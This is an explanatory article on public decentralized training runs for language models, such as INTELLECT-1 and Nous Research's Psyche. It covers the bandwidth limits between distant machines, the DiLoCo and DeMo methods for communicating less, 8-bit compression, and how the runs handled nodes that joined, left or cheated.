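# Public decentralized AI training runs: INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2, Nous Psyche and their successors

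## How AI training is spread over the internet, and what slows it

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines at separate sites that exchange data over the ordinary internet. In the usual arrangement, a centralized run, all the chips sit in one cluster and share a fast dedicated network. Since 2024 several small developers, mainly Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI, have carried out decentralized runs of language models in public. (Covenant AI began as Templar, according to its *checkpoint one*, and older accounts use that name.) In most of these runs, outsiders lent at least some of the hardware.

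Decentralized training is appealing because it could use hardware that already exists. Training a strong language model takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and few organizations can build or rent a cluster of that size. Yet most of the world's AI chips are outside the largest clusters. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-center GPU). The largest data centers held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest may sit idle for long stretches, though it is hard to say how much of it a volunteer network could reach. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* gives idle hardware as the reason for Psyche, the company's training network. Owners can lend GPUs between better-paid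 jobs and withdraw them at short notice, which should make the computing cheap.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) presents decentralized training as a counterweight to the growing concentration of computing power in a few companies and states. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) make a more commercial case for Pluralis, arguing that if each participant holds only a slice of the model, nobody can take the whole, and its value stays with the people who trained it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the leading startups in the field had raised around $145 million by mid-2025. Several of them coordinate their runs through a blockchain, which has not helped the field's reputation. Malhotra of Nous Research told SiliconANGLE (2025) that crypto leaves "a lot of room for grift" and that many of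 the company's researchers had at first opposed using it.

Training over the internet has little appeal for a company that can afford its own data center. Epoch AI considers it a strictly harder engineering problem than training in one place, and expects the largest companies to avoid it. In October 2026, after interviewing 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI, the Decentralization Research Center listed frontier-scale training among the few things that remain concentrated.

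### What a training run does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together predict how a stretch of text continues. The text is split into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token. From the error, the software calculates the gradient, which has one number per parameter giving the direction and strength of that parameter's effect on the error. An optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This is one training step, and a run repeats it many thousands of times. INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's first large run, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with each participating machine processing about a million tokens per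 step.

The network load depends on the size of the gradient, which has one entry for each model parameter, no matter how much text was used to compute it.

Post-training comes next and uses far less text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to predict tokens, but in examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and a program scores them. The update then makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines unusually well because a machine that only writes answers needs an up-to-date copy of the model but doesn't have to exchange data with other machines while it writes.

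### Two ways to divide the work

A single GPU would take too long to train a model of this size and often cannot hold it in memory, so developers divide the job among nodes. A node is one participating machine or small cluster, typically with eight data-center GPUs. Some papers call it a peer.

Under data parallelism, every node holds the whole model and trains on different text. At the end of each step, the nodes average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce and apply the same averaged update, so their copies stay identical. The result is the same as if one machine had processed all of that step's text at once. Each node needs a lot of memory, because a common optimizer such as AdamW stores two numbers for each parameter in addition to the parameter and its gradient. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 160 GB before it processes any text,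 twice what an H100 holds. This is why the nodes have eight GPUs each, and why a person with one gaming card cannot take part.

Model parallelism removes that barrier by giving each node only part of the model. The form relevant to the internet runs is pipeline parallelism, in which the first node holds the first few layers and passes its intermediate results to the node with the next layers, and so on to the end. Gradients then travel back through the nodes in reverse order. Small GPUs can join, but the nodes must exchange data in the middle of every step. Avraham and colleagues calculate that in their 8.6-billion-parameter model, one 4,096-token sequence produces about 671 megabits of intermediate results at each boundary between nodes, which a 200 Mb/s connection needs more than three seconds to carry. Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer, requires even more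 communication. Data centers usually confine it to GPUs in the same machine, and Pluralis did not attempt it over the internet.

Large centralized runs combine these methods. Among the public decentralized pretraining runs, Pluralis's runs split the model between nodes, while INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B used data parallelism between nodes and split the model only within a node, if at all.

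### The bandwidth problem

INTELLECT-1 makes a convenient example, because Jaghouar and colleagues published both its link speeds and its timings. Suppose its nodes had used ordinary data parallelism. A gradient of 10 billion numbers at 4 bytes each comes to 40 GB, or 320 gigabits. The connections between nodes ran at 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s. At 500 Mb/s, sending one gradient takes

320 Gb ÷ 0.5 Gb/s = 640 seconds.

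The computing was much faster. A node of eight H100s finished 100 steps in about 38 minutes, or about 23 seconds per step. If it waited 640 seconds for a transfer after each step, it would be idle about 97% of the time.

Even over the run's fastest links, at 4 Gb/s, transferring 40 GB takes 80 seconds and leaves the node idle 78% of the time. In a data center, InfiniBand networking carries up to 3.2 Tb/s between nodes, enough to transfer the same 40 GB in a tenth of a second. Faster chips would increase the share of time a node spends waiting, because it would finish each step sooner but the transfer would take just as long.

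INTELLECT-1 took roughly 93,000 steps, and waiting 640 seconds at each one would have added up to about 690 days. The actual run lasted 42 days. The 690-day estimate is low because it counts only one transfer per step. In the usual form of all-reduce, the nodes form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. Avraham and colleagues point out that this moves roughly twice the gradient's volume over each participant's link.

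Training bigger models over home connections is even less feasible. Epoch AI calculated that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train on nodes with a typical consumer upload speed of 60 Mb/s. The run needs about 235,000 updates, and each would take about eight days.

Developers usually combine three ways to reduce this idle time. One is to synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each node takes many steps alone (inner steps) before the nodes merge their work in an outer step. Each node then sends a pseudo-gradient, the difference between its weights before and after its inner steps. A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient but is sent less often. In the example, one 640-second transfer after every 100 steps cuts the idle time from 97% to 22%.

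Another approach is to send less data. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the transfer to 160 seconds and, together with the 100 inner steps, brings idle time below 7%. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers and sends only the largest or a random selection. Developers often add error feedback, in which each node records what it left out and adds it to later messages, so that small but persistent signals eventually get through.

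The remaining way is to overlap the transfer with computation. A node starts its next steps while the results of the previous ones are still being sent. If the transfer finishes before the computing does, the node doesn't have to wait. In the example, the 160-second transfer would fit easily into the 38 minutes of computing.

All of this lowers the quality of the training somewhat. The longer nodes work alone, the further their weights drift apart, so averaging them is no longer equivalent to training one model on all the data. Compression discards information, at least temporarily. A node that does not wait works from slightly stale weights. How much quality is lost has to be measured in experiments, since it can't be calculated from bandwidth.

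### Unreliable nodes and untrusted contributors

Nodes also join and leave during a run. Machines often fail in data centers too. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. But Meta could replace a faulty machine with an identical one and resume from the last saved copy of the model. Standard training software is built for this kind of restart. It fixes the list of participants at the start, and if one disappears during an exchange, the operation stalls, times out and ends the job. Borrowed machines can leave permanently and without warning, so a run that restarted each time would hardly advance. Nodes that join midway must first download the current model, which is slow over the internet, and a weak machine can hold up all the others if they wait for it.

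Contributors may also act dishonestly. Those who earn rewards have a reason to fake the work, and saboteurs may want to damage the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that had to guard against participants who copied other people's updates. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that contributors might write rollouts with a smaller model or cut answers short to save computing time.

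The obvious way to check contributors' work is to redo a sample of it and compare the results, but this is awkward for gradients. Two GPUs of the same type can give slightly different results on the same data, because the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers affects the total, and the differences accumulate over billions of operations. A checker therefore has to allow some deviation. Too tight a limit rejects honest contributors, while too loose a limit lets an attacker steadily push the model in some direction without being caught. Nous Research called practical verification an open problem when it described Psyche's design.

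Epoch AI doubts that unreliable nodes or problems of trust will ultimately stop training at scale, and regards bandwidth as the more serious obstacle. It can point to working systems that cope with unreliable nodes. It offers less evidence on trust, and its optimism there looks more like a guess.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

People use "decentralized" to describe at least three properties of a training run, which can occur separately: the machines are in many places, they belong to many owners, and anyone can join the run.

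Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by the number of sites and the number of owners. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site under one owner. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers as a single company's project. INTELLECT-1 had many sites and many contributors. The fourth category, many owners with their machines at one site, has no examples so far. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for cases like GPT-4.5 and "decentralised" for community-provided computing with no central coordinator.

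Public runs differ in who can join and what contributors can do. INTELLECT-1 drew on 30 independent providers of computing power, but Lidin and colleagues class it as whitelisted, meaning that only approved contributors could take part. Their own Covenant-72B was permissionless, so anyone could join if their work passed automatic checks, but contributors needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which excluded nearly everyone. In INTELLECT-2, outsiders could generate rollouts, but only a trusted cluster updated the model. Pluralis let contributors hold the middle layers of its 8.6-billion-parameter model but kept the first and last stages on its own machines.

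Kryś and colleagues set a strict standard for decentralized training, which allows no central coordinator at all, and no system had met it by July 2025. Pluralis's 2026 run would not have qualified either, since a single service run by the company decided who could enter and which part of the model each newcomer received. It is more useful to define a decentralized run loosely, as one whose machines sit at separate sites and exchange data over the ordinary internet, because the bandwidth problem comes from distance and slow links, whoever owns the machines. Who owns the machines and who may join can then be considered separately for each run.

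### How to measure a run, and the runs themselves

The size of a run is the amount of arithmetic it took, in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the backward pass that finds the gradient costs about twice as much. This gives a handy rule for pretraining:

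compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For INTELLECT-1 that is 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Two percentages describe how well a run used its chips. Compute utilization is the share of time nodes spend computing rather than waiting for the network. In the 97%-idle example above, it would be 3%. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is useful operations per second as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. No real run gets near 100% MFU, since chips also lose time moving data inside the machine. When Jaghouar and colleagues measured a node that never communicated with others, its compute utilization was 100% by definition and its MFU was 43.3%. MFU falls roughly in proportion to compute utilization, so if the same node had spent half its time waiting, its MFU would have been about 22%.

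Neither percentage measures how much the model learned. Nodes that never synchronized would have 100% compute utilization but would produce separate, poorly trained models.

The table lists the main public runs but omits some smaller or earlier ones, including a 15-billion-parameter test by Nous Research and a 7.5-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained with volunteers. Nous Research planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, but Lidin and colleagues list it at 1.2 trillion. Nous Research closed the run and turned to other models, according to its post *The Next Phase of Psyche*, and the Psyche Foundation, which hosts the files, last updated them in August 2025. One of the later models, Hermes 4.3, began from an existing 36-billion-parameter model and received only its post-training on Psyche, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*.

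| Run | Developer | Dates | Parameters | Tokens | Type of training | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 Oct–22 Nov 2024 | 10B | 1T | Pretraining | Approved contributors |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | Two weeks; report May 2025 | 32B | 4,096 rollouts per rollout step | Reinforcement learning | Anyone, for rollouts only |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025; files last updated in August | 40B | 1.2T of a planned 20T | Pretraining | Approved contributors |
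| Hermes 4.3 | Nous Research | After Consilience | 36B | Not stated | Post-training | Not stated; 24 nodes took part |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Under way in Dec 2025; report March 2026 | 72B | 1.1T | Pretraining | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs whose work passed checks |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 14 May–23 June 2026 | 8.6B | 500B | Pretraining | Anyone who passed screening, after the first 5,000 steps |

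## Pretraining a 10B model with rare synchronization: INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 was the first public run to pretrain a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over several continents. Prime Intellect, which also runs an exchange for rented GPUs, started it on 10 October 2024 with four nodes and ended it on 22 November, after about 93,000 training steps. The model used Meta's Llama 3 8B design with more layers. The run was unusual because its nodes exchanged data only once every 100 steps, or about 930 times in all. Google DeepMind developed this method, called DiLoCo, and Prime Intellect had tried it that summer on a model about a tenth of the size.

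### The DiLoCo algorithm

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) set out to train one language model on several groups of chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. They adapted federated averaging, which other researchers had developed to train models on mobile phones without collecting the phones' data.

In the formulas below, θ stands for the weights of the shared model, k for the number of nodes, and θᵢ for the copy on node i. One round has four steps:

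1. Every node copies the shared weights: θᵢ ← θ.
2. Each node takes H inner steps alone. At every step it draws a batch x from its own share of the data, computes the error L = f(x, θᵢ), and lets the AdamW optimizer adjust its copy: θᵢ ← AdamW(θᵢ, ∇L).
3. The nodes subtract their new weights from the old ones and average the differences: Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ).
4. A second optimizer, which uses Nesterov momentum, applies the result to the shared weights: θ ← Nesterov(θ, Δ).

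The next round starts from the new θ. After T rounds, each node has taken T × H training steps but has exchanged data only T times.

The differences in step 3 are the pseudo-gradients. Taking old weights minus new ones may look backwards, but an optimizer subtracts whatever gradient it receives, so the shared model ends up moving the way the nodes moved. If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the result would be θ − Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ θᵢ, the plain average of the nodes' models. Douillard and colleagues found that this simple kind of outer step performed poorly, and that Adam, a close relative of AdamW, was unstable in the same role. Nesterov momentum did best. It keeps a running sum m of past pseudo-gradients and uses it at every outer step:

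m ← 0.9m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9m)

INTELLECT-1 used the same two constants. If every round produced the same Δ, m would grow towards 10Δ, and each outer step would move the shared model by seven times the nodes' average movement. Movements that reverse from one round to the next largely cancel out. Douillard and colleagues suspect that this kind of correction is especially useful when each pseudo-gradient sums hundreds of steps.

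H determines how far DiLoCo departs from ordinary training. It is the same as data parallelism when H = 1 and the nodes use plain gradient descent internally, and it amounts to training separate models and merging them at the end when there is only one round and the merge is a plain average.

Two experiments in *DiLoCo* are directly relevant to training on borrowed hardware. The first randomly discarded half of the pseudo-gradients, as an unreliable network might. Even when each node trained on a different kind of text, this raised perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, where lower is better) by only 2.1%. The second changed the number of nodes during training, for instance from eight to four or the reverse. The final model's quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly on when the nodes were present. But *DiLoCo* tested models of at most 400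 million parameters, assumed nodes of equal speed, and found diminishing returns beyond eight nodes.

### Why the nodes synchronized every 100 steps

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, reproduced the main DiLoCo result at Prime Intellect, published their code and extended the method to 1.1 billion parameters. They also tried it on a real network that linked sites in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware at 127 to 935 Mb/s. Each site had one node of eight H100s. The nodes worked alone for 500 steps (H = 500), which took about 67.5 minutes, and then needed about 300 seconds to synchronize, 6.9% of the total time. Because the nodes had different processors and memory, the fastest one finished its 500 steps early and had to wait for the others.

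At the larger size, however, 500 steps between synchronizations were too many. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 11.14 with H = 500 and 10.76 with H = 125, while ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing reached 10.52. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that the batch size was the cause. Each node processed four times as much text per step as in the small experiment, and so four times as much over 500 steps.

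If that is right, the number of steps is a poor guide by itself, and the amount of text per round is a better one. The batch sizes and sequence lengths of the runs give the following comparison:

| Run | Tokens per node per step | H | Tokens per node per round | Perplexity (data parallelism in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo, 150M | 0.52 million | 500 | 262 million | 13.73 (13.68) |
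| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1B | 2.1 million | 500 | 1,049 million | 11.14 (10.52) |
| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1B | 2.1 million | 125 | 262 million | 10.76 (10.52) |
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | 1.05 million | 100 | 105 million | No such comparison |

Prime Intellect's announcement post, *INTELLECT–1*, reported that synchronizing every 500 steps had worked in smaller-scale experiments. For the 10B model the team still chose every 100 steps, which Jaghouar and colleagues call conservative in their technical report. Measured by tokens per round, INTELLECT-1 synchronized two and a half times as often as the better of the two 1.1B runs. Synchronizing every 500 steps would have put it between those two runs, at 524 million tokens per round.

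Short rounds also had practical advantages. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, a 500-step round would have taken more than three hours. A node that crashed late in such a round would have lost most of that work, and a new node might have had to wait just as long to take part.

Lidin and colleagues, whose Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps, write that INTELLECT-1's 100-step interval made the model worse. They were comparing a competitor's run with their own, but the OpenDiLoCo results also suggest that synchronizing less often makes a model worse.

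### Sending each number in 8 bits

INTELLECT-1 sent each number in 8 bits, which reduced a pseudo-gradient from 40 GB to 10 GB. Together with the rare synchronization, this gives the saving that Prime Intellect advertised:

100 (one exchange per 100 steps) × 4 (8 bits in place of 32) = 400.

The 400-fold reduction is relative to data parallelism that sends 32-bit gradients at every step. The reduction would be 200-fold relative to a cluster that already sends 16-bit gradients. The technical report also mentions a 2,000-fold reduction, which assumes 500 steps between exchanges (500 × 4), a setting the run did not use.

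A node compresses the pseudo-gradient one tensor at a time (a tensor is a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix). It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the tensor's values and divides the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal buckets, the number that 8 bits can distinguish. Each bucket is 12σ/256 wide, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The node moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. For each value, it sends only the bucket's number, and the receiver fills in the average of the values that fell into that bucket. Limiting the range to six standard deviations on either side of the mean prevents a few extreme values from widening the buckets and making all the other values less precise.

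INTELLECT-1's nodes added up their pseudo-gradients by passing partial sums around a ring. Rounding errors would have accumulated if the nodes had added in 8 bits, so each node converted the incoming data back to 32 bits, added its own values at full precision, and compressed the sum again for the next node. Compressing each partial sum still introduced some rounding error, but the additions introduced almost none.

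No existing communication library could do this, so Prime Intellect wrote its own. Standard PyTorch operations converted the data too slowly to make full use of a 4 Gb/s connection. The team's C++ version ran more than 60 times faster and converted one piece of data while sending another.

It is harder to say whether the compression harmed the model. Other researchers have found that rounding a model's weights during long training runs makes the model worse, because extreme values emerge and accumulate. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that pseudo-gradients are safer to round, since they contain only the changes in the weights over one round of training. Prime Intellect saw no effect on the loss in its smaller experiments, and OpenDiLoCo had shown no noticeable harm from 16-bit exchange. The argument is plausible but untested at 10B, because nobody trained a second model of that size without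 compression.

Epoch AI notes that DiLoCo and 8-bit quantization were essentially the only methods INTELLECT-1 used to save bandwidth. The nodes did not leave small values out of the data they exchanged. They also did not overlap communication with training, so they stopped computing during each exchange.

### Inside a node and around the ring

The eight H100s in each node shared one copy of the model. Prime Intellect used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a standard technique in which each GPU permanently stores only its own slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer data, here about 20 GB per GPU. To compute a layer, the GPUs collect its missing weights from one another over the fast connections inside the node.

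DiLoCo also has to store the weights from the start of the round, the momentum and the pseudo-gradient, which add about 120 GB at 32 bits. INTELLECT-1 kept these in CPU memory and ran the outer optimizer on the CPU. This is slow, but each outer update took 5 to 10 seconds and happened only once every 100 steps.

Slicing the model also sped up communication between nodes. Each GPU needed to exchange data only with the GPU in the same position in every other node, so the nodes could open several connections at once. On some nodes, this made transfers eight times faster.

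The order of the nodes in the ring mattered as well. With 14 nodes, each one has to send 2 × 13/14 × 10 GB, or about 18.6 GB, per synchronization. Over a 4 Gb/s link that takes about 37 seconds, and over a 500 Mb/s link about five minutes. Since every piece of data has to travel around the whole ring, a single slow link holds up everyone. A background program therefore kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and looked for the ring with the best weakest link:

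max over all rings C of [ min over the links (u, v) in C of w(u, v) ]

Here C is a ring that visits every node once, and w(u, v) is the bandwidth between nodes u and v. This is a variant of the traveling salesperson problem in which only the link with the lowest bandwidth matters, rather than the total length of the route. A ring of fourteen nodes has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. Many are obviously bad. For example, a ring that alternates between American and European nodes crosses the Atlantic at every hop, while one that groups the nodes by continent crosses it twice.

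### Who supplied the machines

Thirty providers contributed computing power, but never all at once. The number of nodes grew from 4 to a maximum of 14, or 112 H100s. Each node processed about 1.05 million tokens per step, so training on a trillion tokens in 93,000 steps required an average of about ten nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the nodes were in at most eight data centers, in five countries on three continents. Some nodes must therefore have shared a data center.

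Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), the model's download page, lists 28 contributors, including Prime Intellect itself, companies such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic, and many individuals under pseudonyms.

Although the launch post had invited "anyone" to contribute, contributors had few choices in practice. Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* told them to pick a ready-made software image on the company's platform and rent a machine with eight H100s. It listed the option to use their own hardware as "coming soon". Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* also reported that users could take part only by renting GPUs that Prime Intellect had selected, at around $20 an hour. Individuals who joined this way were more like sponsors than owners lending out idle machines.

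Lidin and colleagues class the run as whitelisted because, although it was open to people willing to pay, Prime Intellect controlled the hardware, the software and the way contributors joined. The company also avoided the hard problem of verifying that the training had been done honestly. Its system checked only whether nodes were still responding, which was enough because approved providers ran Prime Intellect's own software.

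The team could not know in advance how much computing the sponsors would provide, so it chose a learning rate schedule that let it decide later when to stop. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose over the first 1,000 steps and then stayed constant, whereas many runs lower it along a curve that ends at a fixed step. At step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, the team began to lower the rate and changed the mix of training data. It raised the share of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 55% to 80%. It cut the share of computer code from 20% to 10% because the model already predicted code much better than ordinary text.

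Prime Intellect and Arcee AI then turned the pretrained model into a chat model through 16 rounds of supervised fine-tuning, 8 rounds of training on human preferences and 16 merges of the resulting versions. This stage also used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained in a data center, so not all of the chat model's abilities come from the decentralized run.

### Joining and leaving

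A node that joined midway through training had to download the current weights and AdamW's optimizer state, 120 GB in total. This would take 32 minutes at 500 Mb/s, and it took 30 to 60 minutes in the run.

Prime Intellect originally planned to let the other nodes continue training while a newcomer downloaded the model from one of them. The newcomer would sit out the rest of the round, report a pseudo-gradient of zero at the next outer step, and then train normally. According to the launch post, the download had to finish between two outer steps, or the newcomer's copy would be out of date. Since a round lasted about 38 minutes, many downloads would have missed that deadline.

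Jaghouar and colleagues give a different reason for abandoning the plan. When they tried it, training remained stable overall, but the loss of new nodes jumped slightly during their first steps. To be careful, the team made every node pause until the newcomer had finished downloading. With a dozen nodes, an hour's pause wastes twelve node-hours. This was tolerable only because new nodes arrived every few days. A network in which volunteers came and went by the hour would have been idle much of the time.

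Departures needed a faster response, since a missing node could block the next exchange. Every node ran a separate process that sent a heartbeat signal to a central store every 2 seconds. If no heartbeat arrived for 6 seconds, the system removed the node from the run. A node that left on purpose sent a final message, called a "deathrattle", and the system removed it immediately. A crashing node tried to send one too. When a node disappeared during an all-reduce, the others repeated the operation without it.

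This worked less well when a failure affected only part of a node. To reduce traffic, the eight groups of matching GPUs kept separate lists of the nodes in the run. If one group detected a failure before another, processes on the same machine could have different lists and time out at different moments. Jaghouar and colleagues set the time limits by trial and error and describe the problem as unsolved.

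### What went wrong

Within days, fast connections began to slow down suddenly for no apparent reason, so a ring that had been well chosen an hour earlier could contain a bad link. A ring could also end up with a bad link when a node left and its two neighbors had to connect directly. Some synchronizations across all three continents took twice as long as the median. The team responded by continuously measuring bandwidth, as described above.

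The virtual private network (VPN) caused a more lasting problem. INTELLECT-1 relied on Gloo, a communication library designed for machines on a single private network. Prime Intellect created one with Tailscale, a commercial VPN service that also encrypted the traffic. The launch post presented the VPN as a way around poor internet routes, but it made only some connections faster and others noticeably slower. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that it had become a bottleneck overall, especially between continents.

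In the most serious incident, 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at the same time, which affected training stability, and the team resumed from a saved checkpoint. This is somewhat surprising because Douillard and colleagues had cut their nodes from eight to four without lasting harm, though their models were far smaller and the reduction was planned. Jaghouar and colleagues don't explain exactly what went wrong, and they regard such large simultaneous losses as rare. That may hold for rented machines in data centers, but it seems a less safe assumption for volunteers' machines, many of which could depend on the same provider or electricity price.

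After the run, Prime Intellect replaced its communication software. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) describes the new library, which works over public internet addresses without a VPN. By opening many connections at once, it reached up to 45 Gb/s across western Europe and 25 Gb/s across North America and Europe. INTELLECT-1's fastest links had reached 4 Gb/s, but on different machines.

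The new library also has stricter rules about what nodes can do and when. Earlier internal versions let nodes join at any time, so the programmers had to handle a nearly endless number of combinations of arrivals, departures and half-finished operations, and a node could not tell which point in the training the others had reached. In the new version, a new node waits until the existing nodes vote to admit it at a fixed point in the training loop. A central "master" process coordinates every stage, but the training data and weights do not pass through it. The nodes also compare short fingerprints of their weights, and any node that differs from the rest downloads a correct copy. In tests lasting about eight hours, the system kept working while the testers started and killed nodes at random every half second to a second.

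OpenDiLoCo ran without a master node, INTELLECT-1 used a central store for its heartbeats, and the new library gives a central process authority over all membership. Prime Intellect made training more tolerant of unreliable machines by making its coordination more centralized. Keiblinger and colleagues also describe how to remove the wait in INTELLECT-1 by having nodes begin the next round while the exchange is still under way and apply its result one round late.

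## Compressing every training step: Nous Research's Psyche and Consilience 40B

To save bandwidth, INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged complete pseudo-gradients only once every 100 steps. On Psyche, Nous Research's training network, nodes communicate after every step but send only a tiny fraction of the data. The method began as DeMo (decoupled momentum optimization), which Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research developed with Diederik Kingma, co-inventor of the Adam optimizer. The company then extended it into DisTrO ("distributed training over the internet"), the family of optimizers that Psyche runs. Psyche's largest pretraining run, Consilience, ended after about 6% of its planned 20 trillion tokens.

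### How DeMo chooses what to send

Many optimizers use momentum, as DiLoCo's outer step does. In ordinary data parallelism, every node has the same momentum because all nodes receive the same averaged gradient. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma, 2024) drops that averaging. Each node builds up momentum from its own data and shares only the strongest parts of it.

In the formulas below, gᵢ is the gradient on node i, mᵢ is its momentum, θ stands for the model's weights and η for the learning rate. One training step goes as follows:

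1. Each node adds its new gradient to its momentum: mᵢ ← βmᵢ + gᵢ.
2. It divides the momentum into chunks, for example of 64 × 64 numbers, applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each chunk, and picks out the k largest components.
3. It subtracts those components from its momentum. Everything else stays there for later steps.
4. The nodes send one another the components they picked. Each node averages them, reverses the transform to obtain an update Q, and applies it: θ ← θ − ηQ.

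The DCT, which JPEG image compression also uses, rewrites a set of numbers as a sum of waves. The first component gives the overall level, the next captures a gradual slope from one end to the other, and later ones capture increasingly rapid variation. No information is lost until the node discards some components.

In a simple example, a chunk has four numbers and the node sends one component per step (k = 1). β is 1, so old momentum doesn't fade and the arithmetic stays simple.

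| | Momentum | Components after the DCT | Sent | Left in the momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 8, 3.15, 0, −0.22 | 8, in first place | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| Step 2 | 6, 4, 0, −2 | 4, 6.31, 0, −0.45 | 6.31, in second place | 1.88, 2.29, 1.71, 2.12 |

In step 1 the largest component is the level, 8, so the node sends that. The other nodes reverse the transform and get (4, 4, 4, 4), which is right on average but misses the downward slope. The node subtracts (4, 4, 4, 4) from its momentum, leaving only the slope. In step 2 it adds a new gradient of (4, 3, 1, 0). By itself this gradient has a level of 4 and a slope of 3.15, so the node would send the level again. But adding the slope left over from step 1 brings the slope to 6.31, so the node sends the slope instead. This is called error feedback, and DeMo needs no extra memory for it because the momentum already stores what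 the node hasn't sent.

In practice β is slightly below 1. Peng and colleagues got their best results with 0.995. At that value, a component that a node keeps back shrinks by half in about 140 steps.

The example also shows why the nodes transform the numbers. If the node had sent only the largest number in its momentum, 6, the update would have changed just one of the four weights, whereas a single DCT component changes all four. In experiments with a 300-million-parameter model, the DCT clearly did better than no transform.

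Nous Research explains this by analogy with JPEG, which works because most of the information in a photograph is in its slow variations. The analogy is shaky because neighboring pixels tend to be alike, but there is no obvious reason why neighboring weights should be. Peng and colleagues also tried a random transform, redrawn at every step, and it worked about as well as the DCT. This suggests that spreading each update over many weights matters more than finding slow waves. They kept the DCT because it is fixed and doesn't have to be recomputed. DeMo takes the largest components, whether slow or fast, whereas JPEG consistently favors the slow ones. Favoring slow components in training would have biased the updates toward the same few components.

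### How well DeMo works

Peng and colleagues tested DeMo on models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters. DeMo sent up to 85 times less data per GPU than data parallelism with AdamW, with comparable loss and accuracy. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, the average size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof shows that training still converges with the compression, but not that DeMo performs as well as AdamW on a real model.

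The evidence for DeMo became less favorable over time. The abstract of *DeMo*'s first version, from November 2024, reported better convergence than state-of-the-art optimizers. For a revised version, the team tuned AdamW thoroughly on the 300-million-parameter model and found that DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. Muon, a newer optimizer, did better than both. DeMo still beat DiLoCo when both compressed the data by similar amounts, although the paper's DiLoCo training curves come from nodes that synchronized every 10 steps, far more often than INTELLECT-1's did.

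Another weakness of DeMo is that each node receives more data as nodes are added. INTELLECT-1's nodes could pass partial sums around a ring, so the amount each received hardly depended on the number of nodes. DeMo's nodes pick different components, so each has to receive a separate list from every other node. With chunks of 64 × 64 and k = 32, a node sends 32 numbers out of 4,096, a 128-fold reduction, but with eight nodes the data it receives is reduced only 16-fold. Peng and colleagues say they designed DeMo mainly for a small number of data centers, each acting as one large node.

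### Sending only signs, and applying updates two steps late

Psyche's version of DisTrO changes DeMo in two ways. First, it sends only the sign and position of each component, so the node in the example above would send "plus, first place" and leave out the 8. Nous Research says this makes the data more than three times smaller, which is about what one would expect. If a value takes 32 bits and its position among 4,096 takes 12, replacing the value with its sign shortens each entry from 44 bits to 13.

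Nous Research says the signs carry "all the information needed" to recreate the momentum. This can't be literally true, since components of 8 and 2 would produce the same message. The company presumably means that training turned out about as well without the sizes. That is believable, because other optimizers also work with signs alone, but the company's description of Psyche includes no measurements.

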